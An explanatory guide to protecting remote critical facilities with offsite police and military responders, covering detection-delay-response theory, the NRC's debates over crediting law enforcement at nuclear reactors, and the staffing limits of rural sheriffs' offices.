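# Relying on Offsite Police and Military Responders to Protect Remote Critical Facilities

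## What offsite response is and who provides it

Offsite response is the armed help that police officers or soldiers based elsewhere provide when someone attacks a facility. The onsite force is made up of guards, employed or contracted by the facility, who are already there when the attack begins. Most sites depend on some mixture of the two. A US nuclear power plant has its own armed force and relies on the police for reinforcements. A substation, reservoir or data center in open country, where police officers are fewest, may have one unarmed guard at night, or nobody, and then it depends on the police for its defense.

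### A race against the attackers

Security engineers call the guards, fences, alarms and responders that protect a site a physical protection system. Much of the theory comes from the nuclear field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues security guidance to countries with nuclear facilities, divides such a system into detection, delay and response. In its 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, detection begins when a sensor trips or a guard notices something, and ends only when someone has checked the alarm and judged it genuine. Delay is whatever slows the attackers on their way to the target, mostly walls, doors and cages, though guards can add to it. Response is the effort to stop the attackers before they finish.

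Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides from a US government laboratory, puts the attack and the response on a single timeline. After the first alarm, the defenders have to check it, call the responders and get them to the attackers before the attackers complete their task.

At 2:00 a.m., attackers cut through the fence of a hypothetical pumping station and set off its sensors. A guard checks the camera, decides the alarm is real and reaches the sheriff's dispatcher by 2:04. A deputy twelve minutes' drive away arrives at the gate at 2:16. By then the attackers have crossed the yard, broken through a steel door and started attacking the pumps. They will finish at 2:20, so the deputy is nominally in time, with four minutes to spare.

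According to Sandia National Laboratories, responders can arrive too late because of less delay, later detection or a slower response. Without the steel door, which delayed the attackers by six minutes, they finish at 2:14 instead of 2:20. If the sensors are on the door instead of the fence, they detect the attackers at 2:05, and the deputy sets out five minutes later and arrives at 2:21. If only the deputy's location changes, to the far end of the county, 25 minutes away, he or she arrives at 2:29. The station's owner controls the door and the sensors, but the sheriff decides where the deputy is.

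Moving the sensors does so much harm because delay helps responders only after the attackers are detected. A high fence that attackers can climb unnoticed gives responders no extra time. Sandia therefore advises putting detection toward the perimeter and delay close to the target. It also tells designers to assume that attackers will move quietly until they are detected and then give up stealth, so delay estimates have to hold against people in a hurry. The IAEA points out that no barrier holds indefinitely. If no responders are on the way, a vault door slows a theft but doesn't prevent it. Planners have a formula for comparing delay with response time that allows for uncertainty in each.

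### The jobs responders do

A site may want the police to deter attacks as well as stop them. People leave a facility alone if they think they would probably fail or that the danger to themselves is too great, and a patrol car that passes at irregular hours may encourage that belief. Deterrence is useful, but planners cannot include it in their calculations. Sandia's slides describe it as impossible to measure, and the IAEA warns against treating the absence of attacks as proof that the defenses have deterred anyone.

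Responders have to interrupt an attack and then neutralize the attackers. Interruption means reaching the attackers in sufficient number before they finish. Neutralization means stopping them after that, whether by arrest, surrender, flight or force. Planners also distinguish first arrival, when the first officer reaches the site, from effective arrival, when enough trained and equipped responders have assembled there to act against the attackers. At the pumping station, the deputy arrives at 2:16, but one officer may be unable to interrupt four people with rifles. The station needs effective arrival by 2:20. If the sheriff cannot gather enough responders until 2:45, they will be too late to interrupt the attack.

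*Response Forces and Protective Strategy* (2025) is a course for research reactor operators from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons and materials. It multiplies the probability of interruption (responders arrive in time) by the probability of neutralization (they win once there). If these are 90 percent and 50 percent, the defense works 45 percent of the time. Faster driving improves only the probability of interruption, since neutralization depends on the responders' numbers, weapons, training and knowledge of the site.

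The remaining jobs are closer to ordinary police work. Containment means keeping the attackers from escaping, usually with a cordon around the site and roadblocks beyond it. Recovery means finding and taking back what they stole. Investigation means identifying them and building a case against them. Officers who arrive too late to interrupt an attack can still do all of these.

The value of an offsite response depends on what the attackers came for. Thieves still have to leave with what they took. In the notional cases that the National Nuclear Security Administration uses for teaching, a theft succeeds only when the material crosses the boundary of the protected area, so the onsite force covers the exits, local police block the roads and a tactical team arrives later to retake the building. If the thieves escape, the plan changes to finding and recovering the material. A remote site may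 have an advantage here if only one or two roads lead away from it. The IAEA notes in its 2018 guide to implementing its recommendations that an operator may have limited authority outside its own facility, which leaves recovery mainly to the state.

Sabotage is different because it succeeds as soon as the attackers have had the access, equipment and time to do the damage, which a roadblock cannot undo. Responders who arrive late can still make the site safe for firefighters and repair crews, and they may catch the attackers. That could be acceptable for a well-insured warehouse, but it is a failure for a reactor or a transformer that takes a year to replace.

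### Who comes

Local agencies have primary responsibility for policing in the United States, and state and federal agencies back them up. A remote site that calls for help will therefore get responders from several organizations, each with its own command, usually in roughly this order.

| Responder | What they usually bring | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Site guards | Presence from the first minute and knowledge of the site; often no weapons | The facility's owner or its guard contractor |
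| Sheriff's deputy or town officer | One patrol car, one or two officers | The sheriff, in most states an elected county official; or the town's police chief, who answers to the local government |
| State police or highway patrol | More patrol officers, sometimes aircraft and a tactical team | The head of the state agency and, above that, usually the governor |
| Regional tactical team, often called SWAT | Officers with training and equipment for armed or barricaded attackers, often drawn from several departments | The sheriffs and chiefs who contribute the members |
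| FBI | Federal investigators, bomb technicians and tactical teams | The FBI director and the attorney general |
| National Guard | Troops, vehicles and help with guarding a perimeter | The governor, unless the president has called the unit into federal service |
| Active-duty military | Specialized units and heavy equipment | The president, through the secretary who heads the Pentagon |

The order can change, because a state trooper may be nearer than any deputy and some counties have their own tactical team. But the responders best trained for a serious armed attack tend to come from farther away, and they take time to assemble.

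The National Nuclear Security Administration's course assigns each group a role. Unarmed guards observe, report and communicate. Armed guards do the same but can use their weapons in self-defense. Only an onsite response force is there mainly to fight off theft or sabotage. Local police handle minor incidents, control the area outside the facility and investigate. National teams bring tactical skills and bomb disposal, but the course describes their response time as "likely to be significant". The scheme gives local police no part in defeating a determined armed group at the target, though it is a generic scheme for research reactors, and a well-equipped sheriff's office might do better than it suggests.

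Soldiers have mostly guarded nuclear plants from the outside. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors, wrote in its rule *Design Basis Threat* (2007) that the National Guard and state and local police had provided extra security outside a number of plants. It preferred them there because they can "surge" when needed and do not confuse the chain of command inside the fence. The law also limits what active-duty troops may do inside the country.

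Other countries divide the work differently. France has the Gendarmerie, a military force under the interior ministry that polices most of the countryside and keeps specialized platoons at nuclear power plants. Britain has a separate armed police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, for its civilian nuclear sites. When one national force provides both local policing and the tactical team, a site has fewer chiefs to deal with. The site may still need written agreements, because the IAEA expects that national rules may require them with local police, national police and the military. A national chain of command also does not reduce the distance responders must travel.

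### Defending alone or calling the police

Operators of US power reactors have long had to plan as though no help were coming. They plan against the design basis threat, which is the attacker, defined by number, skills and equipment, that a site must be able to defeat. Designers and inspectors judge the defenses against this fixed opponent. The reactor rules have included a design basis threat since 1979. The exact numbers and weapons are secret, but *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, outlines the threat. The attackers are a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives. They are determined to force their way in and may have an insider's help. The threat also includes bombs in vehicles and boats.

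A design basis threat also divides the work of defense between the owner and the government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission described it in 2007 as the set of attacker features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". Some members of the public wanted the rule to assume at least nineteen attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001, but the agency declined. The owner, the police, the military and other federal agencies share responsibility for anything beyond the threat the agency defined.

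Up to that line, the owner has had to defend the plant alone. In *Proposed Approach for Crediting a Law Enforcement Response to a Physical Attack* (2017), Susan Perkins-Grew of the Nuclear Energy Institute described the policy as requiring the plant to defend itself "without external assistance", then argued for relaxing it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (2025) confirms that owners could not count local, state or federal police toward the defense. They had to keep agreements with police as far as practicable, but the plan had to work even if no police came. That policy is now loosening, and the Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to let owners rely "partially or solely" on police or other offsite armed responders.

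Even guards who are already on site find it hard to stop an attack without help. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has followed the government's mock attacks on reactors for decades. By 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had tested 57 plants, and at 27 of them the mock attackers got far enough that they could have caused a meltdown, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) writes that plants have improved a good deal since then and that about 5 to 10 percent now fail each year. The guards in these tests were already at the plant and knew the buildings, while a tactical team from the next county would have to drive there and work in buildings it didn't know.

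Guards at most commercial sites, by contrast, lock doors, check badges, walk the fence and deter trespassers by being visible. When something serious happens, they observe, report it and call the police. This is sensible for shoplifting, vandalism and copper wire theft, because it keeps the guard out of danger and hands the incident to an officer who can make arrests and radio for help. It works only if the site can tolerate whatever happens before the police arrive.

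Remote sites gradually come to rely on calling the police, partly because nobody requires anything else. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes nuclear energy as one of the few industries with a federally regulated security program. Owners in other industries are often free to decide what kind of attacker to prepare for, and those they have encountered are likely to be trespassers and thieves.

Cost also favors relying on offsite responders, because the sheriff doesn't charge a site for being available. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or a little over four full-time employees, before allowing for sick leave and holidays. Ten armed responders, the current minimum for a reactor, would require at least 42 employees if all ten were on duty around the clock. A nuclear plant with hundreds of other staff and a very large income can absorb that expense. At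 an automated site with a dozen employees, the guards would outnumber everyone else.

Even in the nuclear industry, Lyman writes, owners fought the tougher requirements after 2001 because of their cost. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he calls saving owners money the "clear objective" of the new proposal. Lyman strongly opposes the change, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself expects the package to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years. That figure also covers drug testing and other matters, so it does not show how much owners would save on guards.

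The National Nuclear Security Administration prefers a force on or near the site in many practical situations, because an attack can be over quickly, attackers may be able to delay or block outside help, and the site's own people know the place. The first reason becomes stronger the farther the site is from the nearest police, so remoteness ought to favor keeping guards at the site. But an owner has to pay guards every month and may never face an attack. After ten years without one, relying on offsite responders looks adequate, whether or not they could have arrived in time.

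## Deciding how far a site may count on offsite responders

A planner has to decide how much of the defense may depend on the police before working out how quickly they can arrive. Regulators call this giving credit for outside help. If a plan gives the police no credit, the onsite force has to be able to defeat the attackers without them. If it gives partial credit, the police have a definite job, such as clearing the outer grounds after the guards have held the buildings for several hours. Under sole reliance, the site detects the attack, slows it down and calls for help, and the police do all the fighting.

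A site's remoteness is a reason to keep guards there, and also a reason not to count on the police at all. Some members of the public wanted the NRC's 2007 rule to require self-sufficient defenses, because poor transport and communications could make outside help impossible in some areas. A self-sufficient plan still works when a bridge is out or the county's only two deputies are at a car crash. The owner can also rehearse it at any time, because everyone involved works for the owner. The drawback is that it needs a large guard force, and some of those guards may be there for the tenth hour of a siege, by which time dozens of police officers would probably have arrived.

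Partial credit removes that waste, but someone then has to specify when the police become effective and justify that time. Relying solely on offsite responders costs the least in wages but requires the strongest walls and doors, which have to hold until the responders have arrived, assembled and defeated the attackers. It suits a site where a successful attack would do limited harm, or where the harm would take a long time to develop.

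The NRC has debated these choices for almost twenty years. It at first allowed reactor owners no credit for offsite responders, and it now proposes to allow any of the three choices.

### Where the stand-alone policy came from

The policy that a reactor's guards must defeat an attack without outside help grew out of two replies to public comments. In 2007 the Commission told commenters who wanted self-sufficient defenses that the capabilities of offsite responders were outside the scope of its design basis threat rule. In 2009, when it issued broader security requirements, it wrote that an owner's ability to defend a plant "is not dependent on the availability of offsite responders". NRC staff read the two statements together as an instruction to plan for no outside help, and owners designed their guard forces accordingly.

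In October 2018 the NRC's commissioners asked the staff to recommend ways to give credit for police response. They pointed out that the agency's emergency planning rules already assume that state and local officials will use their best efforts to protect the public in a real emergency. The staff then had to work out how much those efforts would help and at what point in an attack.

### Security bounding time

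After attackers destroy a reactor's cooling equipment, the fuel can take many hours to overheat, and in that time operators may be able to restore cooling some other way. They cannot do so under fire, so the staff asked when the police would have made the plant safe enough for operators to start work.

Doane (2019), in *Crediting Options for Operator Actions and Law Enforcement Response*, called the answer the security bounding time. Margaret Doane, then the head of the NRC's staff, defined it as the time from recognition of an attack until the plant, with police help, has stopped enough of the attackers' interference for operators to prevent a disaster. A planner would use it like this:

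1. List the target sets. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably lead to serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel.
2. For each target set, calculate how long after its loss the damage would begin.
3. Estimate the security bounding time, allowing for the police to travel, assemble, make a plan and carry it out.
4. Compare the two times. If damage would begin before the security bounding time, the guards have to protect that target set without help. If damage would begin later, operators may be able to prevent it, perhaps with the portable pumps and generators that US plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

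Normally an owner can count on an operator's action only if there is enough time, the surroundings are tolerable, the attackers do not interfere, the equipment is ready to use, and the operator has an approved procedure and proper training. After the security bounding time, the owner would not check for interference but would assume that the police had dealt with the attackers, an assumption on which the whole method depends.

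Suppose a plant has a security bounding time of six hours, and operators then need another 90 minutes to connect a portable pump, so the pump can be running at seven and a half hours. If losing one target set would damage the fuel after three hours, the guards must protect that set. If losing another would damage the fuel after twelve hours, the operators have time to start the pump. If losing a third would damage the fuel after seven hours, the planner cannot count on the pump, because it would start half an hour too late even though the bounding time had passed.

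The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fixed this problem in the definition it published in January 2025. The time now runs from the start of the attack, whether or not anyone has noticed it, until the operators have finished. The invented plant's security bounding time becomes at least seven and a half hours, so the guards are again responsible for the seven-hour target set.

Doane's paper also proposed standard times, which varied with the distance to the nearest tactical teams.

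| Expected police response | Bounding time based on police response alone | Bounding time if attackers weaken |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours or less | 8 hours | 6 hours |
| More than 2 hours | 10 hours | 8 hours |

Even with a tactical team two hours away, the staff estimated that useful help would take eight hours, so travel accounts for at most a quarter of that time. The staff started from the FBI's 2008 estimates of tactical response to every operating reactor and added time to muster, plan and carry out the mission. They assumed that the officers would barely know the site and would face more capable opponents than police normally train for. The staff's estimates covered only the plant's outer grounds, and clearing attackers from inside the security fence would be harder.

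The staff preferred the shorter times in the right-hand column, reasoning that attackers lose people and use up supplies. They based that reduction on expert judgment, and Doane admitted that in a few mock attacks the attackers had become stronger by seizing the plant's weapons and equipment. A site without evidence about its likely attackers would do better to plan with the longer times.

### Three ways to use the number

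The staff considered three uses for a security bounding time. In the most cautious, the NRC would use standard bounding times only to choose which target sets to test in mock attacks. If the loss of a target set would take twelve hours to cause damage and the bounding time was six hours, inspectors would test a target set whose loss would cause damage sooner. Owners could not change their defenses based on the standard times, and they would have no new reason to work with the police, since those times depended only on distance.

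The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to go further and have each plant calculate its own time, then use it to redesign its target sets and its defense. In return, the owner would write a tactical plan with the police, sign an agreement and hold drills to check that the plan worked. The staff thought the proposal had merit and continued to study it.

The staff's own alternative was a sliding scale. The more planning and training a plant and its police could demonstrate, the shorter their bounding time would be. They would get less credit for a mission inside the reactor buildings than for one in the outer grounds. Doane wrote that this gave assurance of real help because it tied credit to demonstrated ability. The staff then dropped it because it needed the most work and was the option the industry was least likely to adopt.

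That was a pity, since the sliding scale is the most useful of the three for other kinds of site. A planner at a dam or a substation can assume, without the NRC's permission, that a tactical team that has never visited will be slow, and can shorten the estimated response time after the team has practiced there. The FBI similarly told the NRC's staff that a tour makes officers aware of the hazards and of what they need to do, but that only training under realistic conditions gives them practice in doing it.

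### The commissioners disagree

In July 2020 the staff presented a second paper, SECY-20-0070, under which every plant would have to be able to defend itself for eight hours. An owner could justify a shorter period by counting on the police or on a plan to recall the plant's own off-duty staff. Because this departed from the stand-alone policy, the staff suggested an interpretive rule, in which an agency announces what its existing regulations mean without rewriting them.

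Kristine Svinicki, the NRC's chairman, voted against the interpretive rule because she thought the agency had nothing to reinterpret, not because she distrusted the police. In *Chairman Svinicki Comments on SECY-20-0070*, Svinicki (2020) argued that the stand-alone policy had never existed and that the staff had taken two replies to public comments out of context. She added that the NRC, in another document from the 2009 rulemaking, had considered and rejected the idea that guards must defend a plant without additional responders, and that the regulations required owners to record police assistance in their plans. She told the staff to remove any suggestion of a stand-alone requirement from their guidance and proceed with their work.

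Christopher Hanson voted in favor. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-20-0070* (2020), he called police credit "a significant departure from past agency practice" and said the NRC owed the public an explanation for it. He also wanted any owner claiming less than eight hours to apply for a license amendment, so that the NRC could examine the police's capabilities and the damage calculations before the plant relied on them.

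David Wright also voted in favor, but he wanted the interpretation to take effect immediately, with comments afterward. In *Commissioner Wright’s Comments on SECY-20-0070*, Wright (2021) partly accepted Svinicki's account of the history and thought a public notice would still be useful. Owners would change their security plans through the existing process, which requires approval only if a change makes the plan less effective.

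None of the three wanted to stop owners from counting on the police. They disagreed about whether the practice was new and who should check it. Svinicki probably had the better reading of the documents. But owners had been hiring guards, and inspectors had been judging plants, as if the policy were real, so Hanson was right that dropping it was a major change. The question of who checks matters more for safety. Under Wright's approach, an owner who stands to save money is the first to judge whether replacing guards with police weakens the plan.

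The Commission approved the reinterpretation in June 2024, almost four years after receiving the paper, and published a proposed version for comment in January 2025. It said that owners would remain ultimately responsible for defending their plants and would have to justify their security bounding times. The police would be part of the protection program but not of the plant's security organization, so the NRC's training rules for guards would not apply to them. The notice was closer to Wright's position on approval than to Hanson's, since owners would need permission in advance only for changes that reduced the plan's effectiveness. The agency promised guidance on how to identify those changes.

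### From partial credit to no guards

Under security bounding time, police play a supporting role later in the attack. For new types of reactor, the NRC was already considering letting police handle the entire response.

The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024) proposed letting owners of small modular reactors, and of reactors not cooled by ordinary water, have fewer than ten armed responders on site, or none. Many of these designs contain less radioactive material than a large reactor and might release it more slowly. To qualify, an owner would have to show that radiation doses beyond the site would stay below a set value if an attack caused a release. A plant with no armed responders could then rely on the police, or on armed guards stationed elsewhere, to interrupt and neutralize the attackers. Its own staff would detect the attack, assess it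 and tell the responders what was happening.

Under the proposal, only a plant with no armed responders of its own could use the police in this way. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2024) records the commissioners' instruction to ask the public about a "hybrid approach" that combined guards and police. The commissioners also wanted to know whether the proposal dealt adequately with the uncertainty of relying on local police at a site with fewer guards of its own.

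In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for commercial reactors of any design. PolicyRisk's summary of the rules, *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, describes their physical protection requirements as consequence-based, meaning they depend on how much harm an attack could do. Lyman, the Union of Concerned Scientists physicist, complains that the agency now lets owners of new reactors count on local police instead of providing their own security forces.

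The June 2026 proposal would extend the choice to every power reactor, including those already running. The NRC would delete the ten-responder minimum from section 73.55(k) of its regulations. Each owner would decide how many armed responders the plant needs and record the number in its security plan. A new paragraph, 73.55(k)(5), would let the owner meet the response requirements by other means if the security plan describes those means and the owner keeps a technical justification. An owner would need the Commission's approval beforehand to rely entirely on police or other offsite armed responders, but not to rely on them in part.

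Paragraphs (k)(5) and (k)(6) attach these conditions:

- Barriers must delay the attackers long enough for the responders to interrupt and neutralize them.
- The response must have layers, so that no single failure leaves the plant unable to defeat the design basis threat.
- The contingency plan must describe the police's role in enough detail for the NRC to judge whether the protection is adequate.
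- The owner must have a substitute ready for times when the police are absent or below strength.
- The owner must give the responders information about the plant and offer them periodic training. Police need not meet the NRC's qualification rules for guards, but the owner's performance evaluations must include them.

The conditions set no minimum number of officers and no maximum response time. Even so, a rural plant that relied only on police could find them hard to meet. If the response depends on one sheriff's office, one tactical team or one road, its loss is a single failure. Providing a substitute is a bigger problem, because elsewhere in the proposal the NRC requires substitute measures to give protection equivalent to whatever they replace. A plant that has dismissed its guards has little to replace a tactical team that is busy in another county. It would need a second team within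 reach, or armed guards on call, which would use up some of the savings. The owner would also have to evaluate the performance of police officers whom neither it nor the NRC can order to take part.

All this would apply if the NRC adopts the proposal and enforces it strictly. Existing plants could keep their current arrangements, and the agency expects the new alternatives to suit mainly reactors not cooled by ordinary water. In July, the NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) gave the public more time to respond. The change was still a proposal when Lyman criticized it in September.

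### Whether the police can do the job

Supporters of credit argue that police would certainly respond to an attack on a nuclear plant, so a plan that leaves them out is unrealistic. Owners told the staff in 2018 that leaving them out also caused practical problems. If a mock attack could continue indefinitely with attackers still loose in the outer grounds, operators could never reach their equipment, and the plant had to add more equipment to its target sets. Hanson thought that counting the police would let owners design their defenses "with increased realism". When the NRC announced the 2026 proposal, it quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies, and it promised to reduce unnecessary burden without compromising security (NRC, 2026).

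The argument from realism is good for the later hours of an attack but much weaker for the first half hour, when a realistic plan for a remote site might include only one deputy. It supports giving offsite responders partial credit, with a conservative security bounding time, but supports relying on them alone only if the barriers can hold for hours.

In the Union of Concerned Scientists statement on the 2026 proposal, Lyman said that other community priorities could delay the police and that officers lack the resources and training to fight modern terrorists. The organization took the same position in 2018, when it told the NRC to keep owners solely responsible for defeating the design basis threat.

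The NRC has a partial answer to Lyman. Its 2026 proposal would require owners to show that barriers delay attackers long enough and that something else can replace missing police. Its staff also pointed out in 2019 that police with the right knowledge, equipment and training could be of real help. But Doane's figures support Lyman on speed, since they imply that useful help would begin at least six hours after a nearby tactical team arrives. Better training could shorten that wait, but the proposal would require owners only to offer training.

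In 2019, some of the NRC's own security staff also feared that owners could effectively eliminate target sets by counting on operator actions that might never happen. They thought the industry's version needed a change in the regulations, not just a new interpretation. Their colleagues replied that clear guidance and inspection would prevent abuse. That reply has become less convincing. Lyman writes that the NRC has since cut the resources for some routine security inspections by more than half, and that by 2028 it will observe exercises run by the owners instead of running its own.

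### Whether losing would be tolerable

The case for relying solely on offsite responders at new reactors depends more on the consequences of a successful attack than on the police. Proponents argue that a plant doesn't need a large guard force of its own if a successful attack would release little radiation. The 2026 proposal carries this argument to its conclusion and would exempt the owner from most of the reactor security rules if attackers could not cause a release above the set value even with nobody responding.

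The decision then depends on the dose value. The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors Proposed Rule* sets out a staff member's differing view on the 2024 proposal. The staff member, who worked in the NRC's security office, objected to the choice of 25 rem over two hours (a rem is a unit of radiation dose). That is 250 times the ordinary annual limit for a member of the public, which is 0.1 rem. It is also the limit for emergency workers who are saving lives and have not given informed consent to a higher dose. The staff member argued that people living near a plant are not emergency workers and have not agreed to any exposure.

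The comparison is a little unfair, because the NRC already uses 25 rem as a reference value when it judges whether a reactor's design can cope with accidents, as the staff member acknowledged. But the existing calculation assumes that the safety equipment works, and is meant to make sure that the plant has enough of it. The proposal would use the same figure to decide how much damage saboteurs may do before the NRC counts the defense as a failure. Lyman makes the same complaint about the 2026 version. He writes that saboteurs could cause a meltdown as bad as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the agency would not regard it as radiological sabotage. The NRC expects existing plants to meet the new standard by continuing to prevent serious core damage, though the standard would no longer mention such damage.

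The staff member did not want to ban alternatives to onsite guards, and called the radiation calculation an unnecessary burden on owners. Existing rules already let an owner propose a different security measure by showing that it protects the plant at least as well as the one it replaces. The new route would instead let the owner show that the consequences of an attack are acceptable, and the staff member feared that owners would use it to get around established safety and security standards. The staff member also objected that the calculation may count on people making emergency repairs, whereas the Commission's 2008 policy was to depend less on human action. The NRC says in its 2024 notice that it reviewed a security official's formal objection to the draft and closed it without requiring changes.

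An owner may rely on offsite responders for two different reasons and should know which one applies. The first is that the police will protect the site as well as guards would, which the owner can test with visits, drills and measured response times. The second is that the loss would be tolerable, which depends on the site and its neighbors. An owner who can't prove the first may be tempted to fall back on the second without asking the neighbors.

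### What best efforts are worth

The NRC acknowledges a weakness in all these plans. Owners "cannot compel law enforcement agencies to maintain the capabilities" in their agreements, it wrote in January 2025, and the NRC itself has no authority over the police. It is still confident that the police will honor their commitments, and it expects the best efforts described in its emergency planning rules to extend to an armed attack.

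It is reasonable to predict that officers will try to help, but that prediction is less useful for deciding whether they will succeed. The emergency planning rules deal with measures such as evacuation, where partial success still helps. If half the traffic officers arrive late, most people can still leave. But in an attack, responders who fall short of effective arrival may make no difference, however hard they try.

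Responders who promise only their best efforts can also lose capacity without breaking that promise. If budget cuts reduce a sheriff's tactical team from twelve members to seven, the site's plan will be wrong from that day, and the owner may not hear about it for a year. The NRC conceded in 2009 that some police agencies cannot or will not sign an agreement with a plant, and it asks owners only to make a reasonable effort to reach one.

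Police make their best efforts to protect the public, and the people in danger may be somewhere other than the site. A sheriff with one tactical team will rightly send it to a school shooting rather than to an alarm at an unstaffed substation. Attackers who know this can arrange a distraction. A nuclear plant has a strong claim on the police because its failure could harm so many people. The owner of an ordinary industrial site has a weaker claim and should be more reluctant than the NRC to rely on best efforts. The owner can assume that responders will want to help, but has to find out how many can come, how they are equipped and trained, and how long they will take to arrive.

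### Questions to settle first

An owner or reviewer can choose among no credit, partial credit and sole reliance after answering a few questions. The hypothetical pumping station, where attackers needed twenty minutes to reach and wreck the pumps, illustrates possible answers.

1. *What exactly must not happen, and when does it become irreversible?* If the aim is to save the pumps, the deadline is twenty minutes. If the aim is to keep the town supplied, and the water tower holds a day's supply, the deadline may be a day.
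2. *What could the staff do once the police had made the site safe?* A spare pump that a crew can connect in ten hours makes late help valuable. The spare has to be somewhere the attackers won't find it.
3. *What would the responders have to do?* Blocking the road, searching the yard and fighting through a building need different people and different amounts of time. The plan should give credit only for the job that the responders have agreed to and practiced.
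4. *What else might they be doing that night?* If the same team covers four counties, the owner needs to know who decides where it goes and what would outrank a pumping station.
5. *What happens if they don't come?* The owner might bring in guards when the tactical team is away, shut down vulnerable equipment or accept the loss. If none of these is possible, sole reliance is a gamble on one agency's availability.
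6. *Who bears the loss, and have they agreed to it?* An owner can accept the risk of losing its own pumps. The town should have a say in the risk of losing its water.
7. *Who checks the answers?* The owner saves money by being optimistic about the police, so somebody who doesn't share in the savings should review the plan, and should do so again whenever the police lose people or equipment.

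## Finding out who would come and what they can do

A sheriff's office may have twenty deputies in the county budget but only one on the road at 3 a.m. to respond to an attack. A planner therefore needs to learn who is on duty at the worst hour, what else they cover and what they could do on arrival.

### Whose call it is

In most of the country, the sheriff polices the land outside town limits, town police cover the land inside them, and state troopers patrol the highways and help elsewhere. If an owner lets a small town annex a site in return for a water supply, responsibility for policing it may pass from a sheriff's office with thirty deputies to a police department with four officers. Other agencies may also be involved on federal or tribal land.

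The dispatch center is the best place to begin, because its software assigns each address to an agency. A supervisor there can look up the site and each of its gates in a few minutes. The software may not recognize a new site's address, and a mobile phone call made near a county line may reach the wrong county's dispatcher.

The planner can then ask the responsible agency for its rosters from about ten past nights, including a weekend, a holiday and an ordinary Tuesday. These should list who worked, not who was scheduled, since some scheduled officers may have called in sick. Dispatch logs for the same nights show where those officers were at 3 a.m. and what they were doing. Logs from the county's last few serious incidents show who arrived second and third, which is better evidence than a list of neighboring agencies that have promised to help.

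### Most agencies are small

Brooks (2022), in the US Bureau of Justice Statistics survey report *Sheriffs’ Offices Personnel, 2020*, counted 2,889 sheriffs' offices with general police duties, which employed about 174,000 full-time sworn officers (those with full powers of arrest). The average was 60 officers per office, but 54 percent of offices had fewer than 25 and averaged 11. Another 22 percent had between 25 and 49, and 12 percent had between 50 and 99. The largest 12 percent employed nearly two-thirds of all the officers.

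Town departments are smaller still. *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020* (Goodison, 2022), the companion report, found that 46 percent of departments had fewer than ten officers. About a fifth had four or fewer, which is too few to keep even one officer on duty around the clock. At night the sheriff may cover the town, or an officer may be on call at home. State police agencies average about 1,250 sworn officers each, but they have a whole state to cover.

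Sheriffs' offices also had 16,300 full-time sworn vacancies in 2020, or roughly one position in twelve, according to *Hiring and Retention of State and Local Law Enforcement Officers, 2020* (Arietti and Goodison, 2026). The smallest offices lost about 2,000 officers that year, more than a tenth of their total, and two-thirds of those who left had resigned. A planner who met every deputy in such an office would find several new deputies there two years later.

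These figures are for 2020, and the evidence on staffing since then is mixed. Police chiefs and sheriffs surveyed by the Police Executive Research Forum (2026), a membership body for police leaders, reported that staffing rose 1.4 percent in 2025, returning to its 2022 level. Small agencies may not have shared in the recovery. R Street Institute's *The Policy Agenda Sheriffs Are Ready For* (2026) reports that almost everyone in a room of sheriffs and commanders raised a hand when asked whether their agencies were still short of staff, though the session was about staff shortages and would have attracted people who had them. According to figures the paper cites, agencies have about 91 percent of their authorized staff, and two-thirds have cut other services to keep patrol covered.

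Sheriffs who are short of deputies do not always put patrol first, however, because they can leave a road unpatrolled more easily than a jail unguarded. In 2022 the sheriff of Tehama County, in northern California, moved deputies into vacant court and jail posts and then suspended daytime patrols, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Catastrophic staffing shortage’* (2022). Deputies still patrolled at night, when they also handled the day's non-emergency calls.

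### From twenty deputies to two

Suppose a county sheriff's office has twenty sworn deputies, including the sheriff. The split of jobs below follows the national pattern Brooks found for offices with fewer than 25 officers. The working hours come from a December 2025 presentation by the Sutter County Sheriff's Office in California, whose deputies work seven twelve-hour shifts every two weeks.

| Step | Number |
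|---|---|
| Sworn deputies employed | 20 |
| Sheriff and other administrators | −3 |
| Jail | −2 |
| Courts | −1 |
| Delivering court papers | −1 |
| Dispatch | −1 |
| One detective and one supervisor | −2 |
| **Patrol deputies** | **10** |
| Scheduled hours per deputy per year | 2,184 |
| Training (175), holidays (112), vacation (120), sick leave (100) | −507 |
| Hours each deputy spends on patrol | 1,677 |
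| Patrol hours from ten deputies | 16,770 |
| Hours in a year | 8,760 |
| **Average number on patrol** | **1.9** |

Filling one patrol post around the clock takes 5.2 deputies. If deputies take the four weeks of compensatory leave Sutter County allows, the average number on duty falls to 1.7. If one deputy is recovering from surgery and another is at the academy, it falls to about 1.5.

The number of deputies on duty can also fall below the average. Sheriffs schedule more deputies for the hours when more calls come in, so a county that averages 1.9 may have three on duty on Saturday evening and one before dawn on Tuesday. If that one deputy has arrested a drunk driver and is waiting at a hospital for a blood test, nobody is available to respond.

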